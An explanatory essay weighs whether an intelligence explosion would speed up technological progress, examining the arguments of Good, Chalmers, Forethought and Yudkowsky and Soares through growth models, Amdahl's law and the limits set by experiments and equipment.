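# Would an intelligence explosion speed up technological progress?

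## What the claim says and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Many people who expect one also expect it to cause a burst of invention in which medicine, materials and manufacturing advance by decades within a few years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, contains a typical forecast: AI that accelerates research "could drive a century of technological progress over just a few years".

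Evidence for an intelligence explosion is not automatically evidence for faster technological progress. Technological progress means growth in what people can make and do. New ideas, papers and benchmark scores may lead to it, but they do not count as progress until somebody can make or do something with them.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

The best-known version of the argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

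That last clause jumps from machines that design machines to "the last invention", which takes in whatever else people might want to invent, from drugs to batteries. Good (1962) had spelled out this second step three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that once people had taught a machine its own construction and asked it to design a larger and cheaper one, "there would unquestionably be an explosive development in science", and problems such as those of medicine "would make giant strides every month". By "explosive" he meant far faster than anything that had ever happened in any science. He guessed that this would come in 1978.

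Good's essay does not explain how a better machine designer would produce monthly strides in medicine, beyond suggesting that the machines tackle the hardest problems. He hedged only about the first step, allowing that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. The 1965 paper is no more specific. In an excerpt on organism.earth, Good predicts that the intelligence explosion "will transform society in an unimaginable way".

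The gap remained when philosophers stated the argument more carefully. In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) sets it out in numbered premises: there will be AI of at least human level, soon after that AI beyond any human, and soon after that AI far beyond any human. He concludes that superintelligence will exist. Chalmers also lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the potential benefits, but none of the premises concerns either.

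An intelligence explosion would speed up technological progress if the rate of progress depended on the available intelligence and little else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is unusual in stating this premise outright. In its simplest model, "the pace of technological progress is just a function of cognitive effort", but the paper immediately qualifies this because research also takes physical experiments, equipment and waiting.

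Chalmers quotes an argument whose arithmetic assumes the premise. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made it in 1996 and has since dropped it. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Machines of human ability take two years over the first doubling. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite. Chalmers notes that infinite speed is physically impossible. A more important flaw for the present question is that the series counts only the designers' thinking time. If making the chips adds three months to each generation, no generation can take less than three months, so speed doubles at most four times a year.

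A fixed delay can prevent infinite growth and still allow very fast growth, since four doublings a year is a sixteenfold gain. The rate depends on the length of the delay. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that chipmakers would need many months to introduce a new technology in their factories and produce a stock of new chips, and years to build new factories. They add that AI might shorten these delays.

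### Three accelerations

Discussions of "the explosion" often fail to distinguish between a rise in AI ability, a rise in discovery and a rise in industrial output. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) warned against confusing the intelligence explosion with the separate thesis of a general economic or technological speed-up. His example is a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers run emulations of scanned human brains. Firms can then turn hardware into skilled workers at will, and the world economy doubles in a matter of months, even though no mind in the model is smarter than a living human.

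AI can also become more capable without industry advancing. In the autumn 2026 debate that the economist Noah Smith summarises in his newsletter Noahpinion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel marvels that an AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. If the proof holds, it is a major discovery, but it did not by itself enable anyone to make anything new. The debate also includes a guess by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of a recent acceleration in AI progress at the developer Anthropic. That figure also concerns AI ability, not progress in other technologies such as drugs or batteries.

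In battery development, a laboratory makes a discovery when it finds a promising material. Technology progresses when engineers can build a working cell from that material. Industrial output rises only when factories make cells by the million, which takes ore, machines, power and workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly distinguishes a "technology explosion" from an "industrial explosion", in which robots build the factories that build more robots. It says the industrial explosion would start gradually because people would have to help build the first capable robots. Industrial growth can also affect the earlier stages. In the slowest feedback loop that Davidson and colleagues describe, robots build chip factories, and the extra chips make AI more capable.

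### Four ways to have more intelligence

"More intelligence" is also ambiguous. The baseline here is human-level AI, meaning AI that does a skilled researcher's intellectual work about as well as the researcher would, leaving aside its speed and the number of copies. From there, an AI company could run more copies, make each copy think faster, make each copy think better, or make the copies work together better.

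The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar division in his book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, he distinguishes faster minds, qualitatively better minds, and collectives of many lesser minds. A collective improves either by adding members or by organising them better, and it is useful to separate these two changes because they have different effects.

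More copies allow more attempts at once, which helps most when a task can be split into parts. Faster thinking shortens every step that consists of thinking and, according to the reading guide, makes the outside world seem very slow to the thinker. Better thinking might produce an idea that no number of ordinary researchers would have had, or get more out of the same data. Better coordination avoids duplicated work and meetings. Good wrote in 1962 that human committees communicate "via the slow medium of speech", whereas machines could link up closely enough to act as one.

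None of the four implies the others. Chalmers points out that a speed explosion could happen without an intelligence explosion, and vice versa. Most forecasts still combine all four into one number. They start with cognitive labour, which is the thinking part of research (reading, reasoning, designing, coding, interpreting), whether people or machines do it. Research effort is the total quantity of that labour, adjusted for quality. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* measures the AI share informally, as the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much.

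The single number is convenient, but it doesn't distinguish faster thinking from faster results. Patel, for instance, argues in the Noahpinion piece that automated researchers already work about ten times as fast as people and never stop for the night, so each would do roughly fifty times as much work in a week. The arithmetic is about right, since a week has 168 hours against a working week of about 40, and working ten times as fast makes the factor 42. But this measures hours of thinking, and fifty times the hours would give fifty times the results only if thinking were the only thing limiting them.

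### Capability gaps

A capability gap is the distance between what people can do now and something physically possible that they want. Issues in Science and Technology's *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* uses nearly the same phrase for missing tools in science. Cheap DNA sequencing once filled such a gap, and biologists have since built on it in ways its developers never foresaw. Gaps differ in what is missing, and household examples show this as well as scientific ones do.

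| What is missing | Everyday example | What more intelligence can do |
|---|---|---|
| An idea | A sofa will not go through the door until someone thinks of unscrewing its legs | Supply the idea |
| An observation | A ceiling drips, and nobody knows which pipe leaks without opening it up | Infer more from the stains, or choose the best place to look |
| Equipment | A locksmith knows the exact shape of a key but has no machine to cut it | Design a machine, which somebody must then build |
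| Elapsed time | A gardener wants shade from a tree that is still a sapling | Find shade some other way |
| Permission | A homeowner has drawings for a loft and waits for the council to approve them | Write a stronger application |
| Physical possibility | A cook opens the fridge to cool a closed kitchen, and the fridge releases its heat into the same room | Discover sooner that no fridge will do it |

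By the definition above, the open fridge is not a capability gap, since nothing can close it. The table includes it because people who have failed at something for decades often cannot tell whether they lack an idea or are attempting the impossible. One of the editors of the 1962 volume added a note to Good's essay suggesting that even a very good artificial intelligence might be unable to solve some problems for a very long time. The editor's example was psychical research, which probably illustrates more than the editor intended, because no increase in intelligence will find psychic powers if they do not exist.

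Most real gaps lack several things at once. Cheap sequencing, for example, took a large government project, academic discoveries and industrial innovation, according to Issues in Science and Technology. In such cases one missing item can be a bottleneck, an input or step that limits the whole process however much the others grow. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about which items in this table the valuable gaps lack. People who think most of those gaps lack an idea will expect a great many inventions, while people who think most lack observations, equipment or time will expect far fewer, unless greater intelligence lets us work around what is missing.

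### The premise as a formula

Economists who study growth have a way of writing the hidden premise down. An idea production function is a formula that relates the rate of progress to research effort and to how much people have already discovered. A common version is

g = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

Here g is the yearly growth rate of technology, R is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponents λ and β represent two kinds of diminishing returns, in which each further unit of an input adds less than the one before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which uses a function of this family, uses their usual nicknames, "stepping on toes" and "fishing out". Stepping on toes is the waste that occurs when many researchers work at the same time and duplicate each other's work or attempt in parallel what would go better in sequence. The exponent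 λ captures this waste and usually lies between 0 and 1. Fishing out means that the easy discoveries are made first, so maintaining the same growth rate takes more and more effort. A β above 0 captures this effect.

Round numbers make the behaviour visible. They are for illustration and are not estimates. Let λ be ½ and β be 1.

- Multiply research effort by 100, and growth speeds up by the square root of 100, which is 10.
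- The gain then fades. By the time technology has doubled, the growth rate has halved, and restoring it takes four times as much effort.
- If effort stays 100 times above its old path for good, technology ends up 10 times above its old path, and growth drifts back to the rate it had before.

So a single jump in research effort, however large, speeds up progress only temporarily. A lasting acceleration requires effort to keep growing faster than it did before. This is why growth rates are central to the Forethought argument. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while AI research effort would grow at least twenty-five-fold a year if current trends continued after it matched the human total.

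The formula also contains the premise, because its only input is R. It leaves out telescopes, patients, factory time and permits, so anyone who uses it assumes either that these grow along with research effort or that a shortage of them does not matter much.

### Waiting, and what it does to speed

The speed of technological progress can mean latency or throughput. Latency is the time one project takes from start to finish, and throughput is the number of projects that finish in a given time. In a scenario in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, an AI emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which return the finished proteins within 72 hours. If the AI already knows which ten proteins it needs, it can order them together and have them in three days. But if the design of each protein depends on tests of the one before, ten rounds take at least thirty days, even if the AI thinks instantly.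 Extra copies of the AI would raise throughput by letting it run a thousand such chains in parallel, but each chain would still take at least thirty days. Faster thinking reduces only the part of latency spent thinking.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, holds that speeding up one part of a process saves time only in proportion to the time that part takes. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate it with a shopping trip in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The trip takes three hours, two of them spent riding a horse to the grocer and back. A car that is ten times as fast cuts the travel to 0.2 hours, but the hour in the shop stays the same, so the whole trip takes 1.2 hours and is 2.5 times as fast. Even with instantaneous travel the trip would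 take an hour, so no vehicle could make it more than three times as fast.

In general, if a share p of the time goes on the part that speeds up, and that part becomes s times as fast, then

overall gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

For the shopper, p is ⅔ and s is 10. For research, suppose thinking becomes 1,000 times as fast, so s is 1,000. A project that was half thinking and half waiting then finishes only about twice as fast. If thinking took 90 percent of the time, the project finishes about 10 times as fast, and if it took 99 percent, about 91 times. The result depends far more on the share of time spent thinking than on how much faster thinking gets. That share is hard to know because it varies from field to field and researchers have had little reason to record it.

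The law doesn't settle the matter, for two reasons. First, it treats the share as fixed, but a good enough thinker might rearrange the work. The If Anyone Builds It supplement uses the shopping trip partly to say that it is too gloomy, since a mind can often think of a faster test or a way to do without one. Second, the law describes a single process, and technology as a whole consists of many. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that overall progress follows the average across fields, not the slowest one, so computing could advance rapidly while medicine stood still. Economists treat rearrangement more generally through the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

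### Who believes what

Four positions have grown up around the hidden premise.

Writers at Forethought, including the philosopher William MacAskill, think that progress depends on the amount of research effort. They grant that experiments and equipment will slow progress, but they expect AI effort to grow so much that a century of progress within a decade is still more likely than not.

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on the quality of thinking more than its speed. They concede in the supplement that minds a thousand times as fast would not necessarily deliver technology a thousand times as fast. But they think humans run so many experiments largely because they reason poorly from existing data, and that a much better mind would need far fewer.

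The writer Kevin Kelly and the AI researcher François Chollet reject the premise. They argue that a lack of thinking seldom holds back progress, because people solve problems with experiments, tools, institutions and accumulated culture, and greater intelligence does not by itself provide these.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and some growth economists accept that the gain could be large but deny that it is open-ended. They think the slowest inputs limit it, and the dispute is over how high that limit is and how quickly intelligence could raise it.

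## The view that progress follows the amount of research effort

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the fullest case for this view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They ask readers to imagine that all the technology we would have by 2125, if progress kept the pace of the last hundred years, arrived within ten years. If the last century had been compressed in the same way, people would have landed on the moon in mid-1929, about three years after the discovery of nuclear fission.

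Their argument that AI will probably bring about such a decade has four steps:

1. Human research effort grows slowly.
2. AI cognitive labour grows many times faster.
3. Once AI can do the work of researchers, total research effort grows at the AI rate.
4. Technological progress follows total research effort, so a century of it fits into a decade.

### How fast the two kinds of effort grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They base this on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which also found that each researcher achieves less than before. Growth in human effort is unlikely to speed up for long, because the supply of researchers ultimately depends on population, whose growth is about 1 percent a year and slowing.

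The AI figure combines two trends as they stood in early 2025. The stock of hardware for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends meant that each year the available hardware could run 25 times as many copies of an equally able model. The evidence for falling costs is a price comparison with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in late 2022. Less than three years later, a model that scored better on a broad knowledge test cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop.

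MacAskill and Moorhouse think the 25-fold figure is an underestimate. It leaves out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, which Anthropic informally estimates are worth another threefold increase a year. It also assumes that AI companies use every gain to run more copies, when smarter copies might be more useful.

The claim that AI effort grows 600 times as fast as human effort comes from dividing a yearly increase of 2,400 percent by one of 4 percent. This exaggerates the difference, because both kinds of effort compound. Human effort doubles about every 18 years, while AI effort would double between four and five times a year, or about 80 times as often. That is still an enormous difference, and enough for the argument.

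It is less certain that more copies of an AI would mean more research. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research effort rises in line with the number of AI researchers, but they acknowledge room for disagreement. A model that answers exam questions at a five-hundredth of the old price may not reduce the price of research by as much. The web edition of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concedes that such tests miss long chains of tasks and knowledge that is hard to write down.

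### What happens at parity

AI adds little to total research effort until it approaches parity, the point at which it contributes as much as human researchers do. If AI effort grows 25-fold a year, it equals 4 percent of human effort one year before parity and 25 times human effort one year after. Research as a whole could therefore look almost normal until shortly before parity.

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI that starts out equivalent to 100,000 expert researchers, in a world with roughly ten million human researchers. If the AI research effort grew 25-fold a year, it would match the human effort in about 17 months. If it grew fivefold a year, it would take just under three years.

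All this requires AI to do almost all of the thinking in research. If people still had to do some essential part of it, the supply of people would continue to limit total research effort. Noahpinion allows for this possibility, citing signs that AI is improving more slowly at open-ended conceptual research than at other things. Its author would nonetheless bet against the limit lasting much longer.

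In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, MacAskill gave what he considers the best counterarguments. One is that AI able to replace human scientists may be a long way off. The other, which he finds the most plausible, is that governments and the public may deliberately slow things down, much as they have prevented human cloning. Either would delay the growth in research effort, but neither is a reason to doubt that technological progress would speed up once effort grew.

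### How much effort a century takes

Suppose, as a toy example, that productivity has grown 1 percent a year while research effort has grown 4 percent a year, and that this relationship continues to hold.

- Over a century, productivity grows by a factor of e¹, or about 2.7.
- Over the same century, effort grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55.
- To get the century's gain in a decade, effort must therefore grow 55-fold in ten years. That is 40 percent a year if growth compounds continuously, or 49 percent if it compounds once a year.

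This calculation already includes diminishing returns, since research effort has to grow four times as fast as productivity. MacAskill made a similar point to 80,000 Hours. People's predictions for 2125 already include any slowdown they expect over the next century, and he claims only that the progress they expect by then would come sooner.

The toy calculation overstates how quickly technology speeds up, because it assumes that technology responds at once when effort starts growing faster. In the idea production function, the growth rate of technology depends on the level of effort, which takes time to build up. MacAskill and Moorhouse use that function with λ = 0.75 for stepping on toes and β = 2.4 for fishing out. With human effort growing 4 percent a year, these values give technology growth of 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25 percent a year.

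For technology to grow ten times as fast from the first day, research effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To hold that pace as discoveries get harder, effort must then grow 40 percent a year, or about 29-fold over the decade, for a total increase of about 620-fold. If effort rises smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it has to roughly double every year, or grow about 1,000-fold over ten years.

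MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this requirement with a scenario they call conservative. In it, power shortages have stopped the growth of training compute by the time AI reaches parity, and AI does not set off a feedback loop of improvements to its own software. Algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the hardware for running models doubles each year. AI effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. By their formula, technology ends up around 50 times as advanced, which would have taken more than 300 years at the old rate. In their aggressive scenario, effort grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred-trillion-fold in total.

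The conservative scenario is less cautious than it looks. Elsewhere in the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse project gains in algorithms by assuming that they stay proportional to growth in training compute. In this scenario, algorithms become 10,000 times as efficient even though training compute doesn't grow. If algorithms stopped improving too, the only growth would come from hardware doubling every year, which gives about 1,000-fold over the decade. That is just enough for a century of progress, with no margin for delays from slow experiments.

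They also say that if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, total research effort would still grow far faster than before. If this means a hundredth of the present yearly increase, the growth rate would be about 24 percent a year. That is six times the growth rate of human research effort, but well below the yearly doubling that their model requires.

### What machine researchers would not have to learn

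The values of λ and β come from the history of human research, so they reflect human limitations that machines may not share. One is the burden of knowledge, the growing time that people need to reach the frontier of a field as results accumulate. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008) writes in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* that a person is "born with little knowledge and absorbs information at a limited rate". A company can instead copy a trained AI model, along with what it has learned.

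Jones looked for signs of the burden in 2.1 million American patents granted between 1975 and 1999, and used public records to find the ages of about 55,000 inventors. The average team grew from 1.73 inventors to 2.33. Among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Inventors working alone also became less likely to switch fields between patents.

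Jones was surprised to find that in fields with more accumulated knowledge, inventors worked in larger teams and specialised more, but were hardly any older at their first patent. He suggests that people will study for only so long, whatever their field, so in deeper fields they learn a narrower part and rely on colleagues for the rest. In his example, Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out the architecture of the microprocessor but did not know how to turn it into a working chip, and perhaps only Federico Faggin knew how.

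An AI system could hold all three men's knowledge at once. Noahpinion argues that AI "annihilates" the burden because it can absorb a whole literature quickly and combine results from distant fields. It describes a project in which OpenAI gave thousands of AI agents a dataset on how disrupting particular genes affects cells across the mouse brain. Each agent took one disruption, searched the literature and proposed explanations. The research team estimated that people working through the disruptions one at a time would have needed months to a year. However, the agents produced leads for further experiments.

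If machines do escape the burden, the required research effort falls. Jones shows that the burden slows growth in much the same way as fishing out does, so some of the measured β may reflect human learning time rather than a shortage of easy discoveries. If, for illustration, learning time accounts for half of it, β for AI researchers would be 1.2, and a century of progress in a decade would need about 130 times the effort instead of 620.

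A similar correction applies to stepping on toes. When a country trains more scientists, it has to recruit less able ones, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the economists Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the apparent effect to this. Copies of an AI model are all equally able, so adding more of them would not lower their average ability.

It isn't clear how large the burden is. The essay *Against the burden of knowledge* points out that discoveries often make old learning unnecessary. Astronomers who wanted to improve on Copernicus didn't have to master Ptolemy's elaborate system, and chemists didn't have to study alchemy. If this happens often, machines gain less by escaping the burden, because people were escaping it too. Jones's patent data suggest that, over those 25 years at least, new discoveries did not make old knowledge unnecessary fast enough to stop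 inventors from specialising.

### What the past ratio leaves out

The main objection to the argument is that research equipment grew along with the number of researchers. Economists who compare the growth of research effort with the growth of productivity are therefore observing what researchers achieved with steadily more and better laboratories, microscopes, particle accelerators and pilot plants. An intelligence explosion would begin by multiplying only the thinking, and the comparison doesn't show how much progress the same growth in thinking would have produced with the equipment held fixed.

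The toy calculation can show how much this matters. Suppose thinking accounts for only part of past progress, equipment accounts for the rest, and the stock of equipment stays the same for the decade.

| Thinking's share of the credit | Growth in thinking needed for a century in a decade |
|---|---|
| All | 55-fold |
| Half | About 3,000-fold |
| A quarter | About 9-million-fold |
| A tenth | About 200-million-billion-fold |

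If thinking accounts for half of progress, the conservative scenario's ten-million-fold growth is far more than enough to produce a century of progress. If its share is a quarter, that growth is barely enough, and if it is a tenth, even the aggressive scenario falls far short. Under the fuller formula, which allows for the time technology takes to respond, the conservative scenario with equipment frozen produces a century of progress only if thinking's share is at least about half.

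MacAskill and Moorhouse put the share at 70 percent because labour accounts for about that much of American spending on research and development. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill gave a figure of 80 percent when the interviewer suggested that progress comes mostly from pipetting and other manual work. Neither figure measures thinking alone, because laboratory wages also cover manual work. MacAskill and Moorhouse respond that AI might also replace some of laboratories' current non-labour spending.

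Other things besides equipment also grew alongside researchers. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that research and development accounts for only about half of the growth in American total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The other half comes from sources such as better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. If that half stays at its old pace, research has to go 19 times as fast for total factor productivity to grow 10 times as fast. AI could also improve management, but that is a separate argument from the one about research effort.

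### How MacAskill and Moorhouse reply

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment by raising the required growth in effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. They explain in a footnote that if thinking's share is 70 percent and equipment does not grow, the initial jump in effort has to be 3.73 times as large, and effort must then grow about 43 percent faster. Those figures give a total of roughly 7,400-fold, which is within the 10,000-fold allowance.

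They then compare the 10,000 with what AI would supply. The text mistakenly gives the low estimate as ten-billion-fold, but the figure in their table for the conservative scenario is ten-million-fold. The smaller number is still a thousand times the requirement.

Proponents of this view also expect AI to get more research out of the same equipment. If experiments became the scarce input, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on choosing the most informative ones and analysing every result. AI systems could also re-examine old data and replace some physical tests with simulations. Companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories, where people would at first do the manual work under AI direction and robots would later take over.

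These are good reasons to think that a fixed stock of equipment would yield more than it does now, but they don't establish how much more. The allowance also depends on a formula in which enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. Economists who treat thinking and equipment as complements reject that formula and conclude that the gain has an upper limit.

Another footnote shows how much depends on the choice of formula. It considers a case where AI researchers start with tasks that many can do at once, then gradually run out of them, until almost all the remaining work is experiments that must be run one after another. MacAskill and Moorhouse represent this by having each tenfold increase in effort add about 2.6 percentage points to the growth rate. A ten-million-fold increase then raises productivity growth from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent. That is above the tenfold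 target, but the formula omits fishing out, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear" when it is included.

The result is weaker than the footnote suggests, because growth reaches 19.6 percent only at the end of the decade. If effort rises fivefold each year, growth averages about 10.6 percent over the ten years, which amounts to about 70 years of progress. That would still be extraordinary, but the drop from more than 300 years to 70 comes entirely from a different assumption about how well research divides into parallel tasks. The assumed growth of AI is the same in both cases.

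They also reply that fast fields can make up for slow ones, since overall progress is an average. MacAskill's example of a slow field is nutrition, where an ideal trial of how early diet affects lifespan would take about 70 years. The fields that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects to advance quickly include mathematics, computer science and theoretical economics. The paper counts advances in these fields as technological progress because it uses the term to include scientific and other intellectual advances. If technological progress means only gains in what people can make and do, a century of mathematics in a decade might add little to it. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't know how much knowing all of mathematics would change the world, and that it might matter less than the atomic bomb did.

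An average also doesn't show when any particular invention would arrive. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult specific technologies are to build. It proposes choosing one technology, stating how many AI workers there are and what equipment they control, and estimating how long they would need to build it. The only public example Epoch AI could think of is Damon Binder's work on solar power. Binder designs a minimal solar system that an economy with plentiful robot labour could build, and finds that the system could double in size within weeks. His calculation assumes the robots already exist, so it doesn't estimate how long the research to produce them would take.

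## The view that better minds would need far fewer experiments

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that extra thinking can partly replace experiments, at a rate they estimate from research spending. Yudkowsky and Soares think a better mind would change that rate because it would learn more from each observation.

By Amdahl's law, faster thinking alone can at most double the speed of a project that spends half its time waiting for experimental results. If the thinker also needs only a tenth as many rounds of experiments, the waiting falls to a twentieth of the project's original total time, and the project can go up to 20 times as fast.

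### How much one observation can tell

Yudkowsky made the case in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), set on an Earth where one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, instead of one in a million. Stars begin to flicker, one each second, and each flicker gives one binary digit. After about seven weeks people have 4.2 million digits, about as much data as a small photograph. They work out that the digits form a picture, possibly of objects in a space with five dimensions. Further pictures arrive ten years apart, and by the third one physicists have inferred much of how the objects move.

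Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

He accepts that there is a limit to how much a given amount of evidence can teach. On average, one yes-or-no answer can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Suppose a machine has a fault with a million equally likely causes. An engineer who checks them one at a time needs about 500,000 checks on average. An engineer who can always find a check that splits the remaining causes in half needs 20, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. If each check gives the wrong answer one time in ten, it supplies only about half as much information, and the minimum rises to about 38.

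A mind that chose its tests well could need vastly fewer of them, provided that some tests divide the possibilities evenly and somebody can carry them out. The story leaves this gain out because its characters can only watch the sky.

The theoretical limit is much higher than anything in the story. Yudkowsky takes it from Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that considers every hypothesis a computer could express, favours the simpler ones and updates them all on the evidence. It would need infinite computing power, so we cannot infer from it how close a real machine would come. There was little evidence from real machines when Yudkowsky wrote. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, discussed a program that found physical laws in data. One commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". The program's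 designers had set it to look for quantities that stay constant, in a situation where doing so was bound to help.

### Ways to do without an experiment

The If Anyone Builds It supplement lists several ways a better thinker could avoid or shorten experiments. Each also requires something that thinking does not provide.

| Method | Example | What it still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Get more from old data | Known oddities in Mercury's orbit supported general relativity | Somebody must have recorded the relevant data |
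| Simulate | A robot's controller learns inside a computer | Rules that are accurate enough and quick to compute |
| Run many quick tests at once | Several unreliable tests replace one slow, reliable test | Equipment, and tests that do not share a flaw |
| Ask several questions in one test | One engineered bacterium makes a whole set of drugs | Results that somebody can disentangle |
| Build for every likely answer | A device works whichever of ten guesses is right | A design that can cover all ten at a bearable cost |

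Running quick tests in parallel can work very well if their errors are independent. If five such tests are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right 99 percent of the time. But if all five use mice, and mice respond to a drug differently from people, the tests will share the same error and taking the majority won't correct it.

The supplement's main historical example is Einstein. It says that eight years passed before anyone tested general relativity on new data, during the solar eclipse of 1919, and that the delay blocked no real progress because Mercury's orbit had already confirmed the theory. But Einstein completed the theory in late 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse. Eight years is correct only if counted from 1911, when he published an earlier prediction of how far the Sun bends starlight, which was half the correct size. He corrected it by finishing the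 theory, before anyone had measured the bending. That correction supports the supplement's argument better than the account it gives.

Still, the data on Mercury existed only because astronomers had observed the planet for generations. The supplement also suggests that a faster civilisation could have tested the theory sooner by observing the effects of black holes, or within a day by comparing clocks on satellites. Those tests don't require waiting for an eclipse, but they do require powerful telescopes or spaceflight.

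Its other large example is the Human Genome Project, which was planned to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. Researchers finished two years early and $300 million under budget, after mapping most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. Intelligent people found and eased the bottleneck, but the project still took 13 years, much of it spent on the work that made the last two years so productive.

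People already test less and think more when tests take a lot of time or money. The supplement gives the example of programmers, who try things constantly because a failed trial sets them back very little, whereas the engineers of a space probe think for years and pack as many instruments aboard as they can. A better mind could presumably replace even more testing with thought, though these examples don't show how much more.

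### Are experiments already as fast as they can be?

The futurist Anders Sandberg once asked an email list what most limits how fast intelligence can amplify itself. His candidates were economic growth, investment, the gathering of empirical information, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and the speed of light. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel responded to all seven.

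Most of the answers concern AI improving itself. Governments would fund this for fear that another country would do it first. If the software proved too complex to improve, the AI could move to faster hardware. Neurons exchange signals only about once a millisecond, so electronics could run much faster than neurons before bandwidth or the speed of light became a limit.

Loosemore and Goertzel are less certain about experiments. They admit that nobody can know in advance which slow processes are unavoidable. For example, a researcher who seems to have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow might get the same information from an ingenious experiment on a tiny sample. They argue that research laboratories are short of good scientists, and that it would be a strange coincidence if experiments had also reached their maximum speed, because the two limits are unrelated. They conclude that more scientists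 would find faster ways to experiment.

This is a good argument that experiments could go faster, but not that they could go a thousand times faster. A sensible laboratory director spends money on scientists and equipment until another dollar would achieve about the same on either, so both remain scarce. Loosemore and Goertzel conclude that AI a thousand times as capable might bring a thousand years of science and technology in one year, but only if the speed of experiments does not become a significant factor. Whether technological progress would speed up that much depends mostly on whether that assumption holds.

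Yudkowsky also notes that most laboratories stop at night so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that the researchers, rather than the instruments, limit the pace of work. He makes exceptions for high-energy physics and astronomy, where every minute on the apparatus is scheduled. Doubling the speed of all the astronomers, he writes, would just make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. For other fields, the inference is weaker than it seems, because cells keep growing overnight and researchers may stop work partly because they have to wait for them.

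### Humans and other apes

Yudkowsky uses evolution as evidence that better minds would be worth so much. His 2013 paper is about how much more intelligence a mind gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself, which he calls returns on cognitive reinvestment. He compares this process to a nuclear reactor in which each neutron leads to k further neutrons on average. If k is one half, the first improvement leads to another half as large, then one a quarter as large, and the total never exceeds twice the first. If k is slightly above 1, growth continues at a manageable pace, as in the world economy. If k is well above 1, the result is an explosion.

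Yudkowsky thinks k could be high because intelligence was fairly easy for evolution to improve. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and each improvement does not seem to have taken ten times as long to evolve as the one before. Our ancestors' brains also kept growing even though brains use a lot of energy, about a fifth of the body's total in humans, so the benefits of extra thinking must have continued to outweigh the energy it used. A modest biological change was followed by farming, nuclear weapons and a Moon landing, and another such change might have consequences as large.

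Brain size alone doesn't explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Elephants have 267 billion neurons, three times as many as people, according to the writer Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Yudkowsky agrees that most of the gap probably lies in how the brain works.

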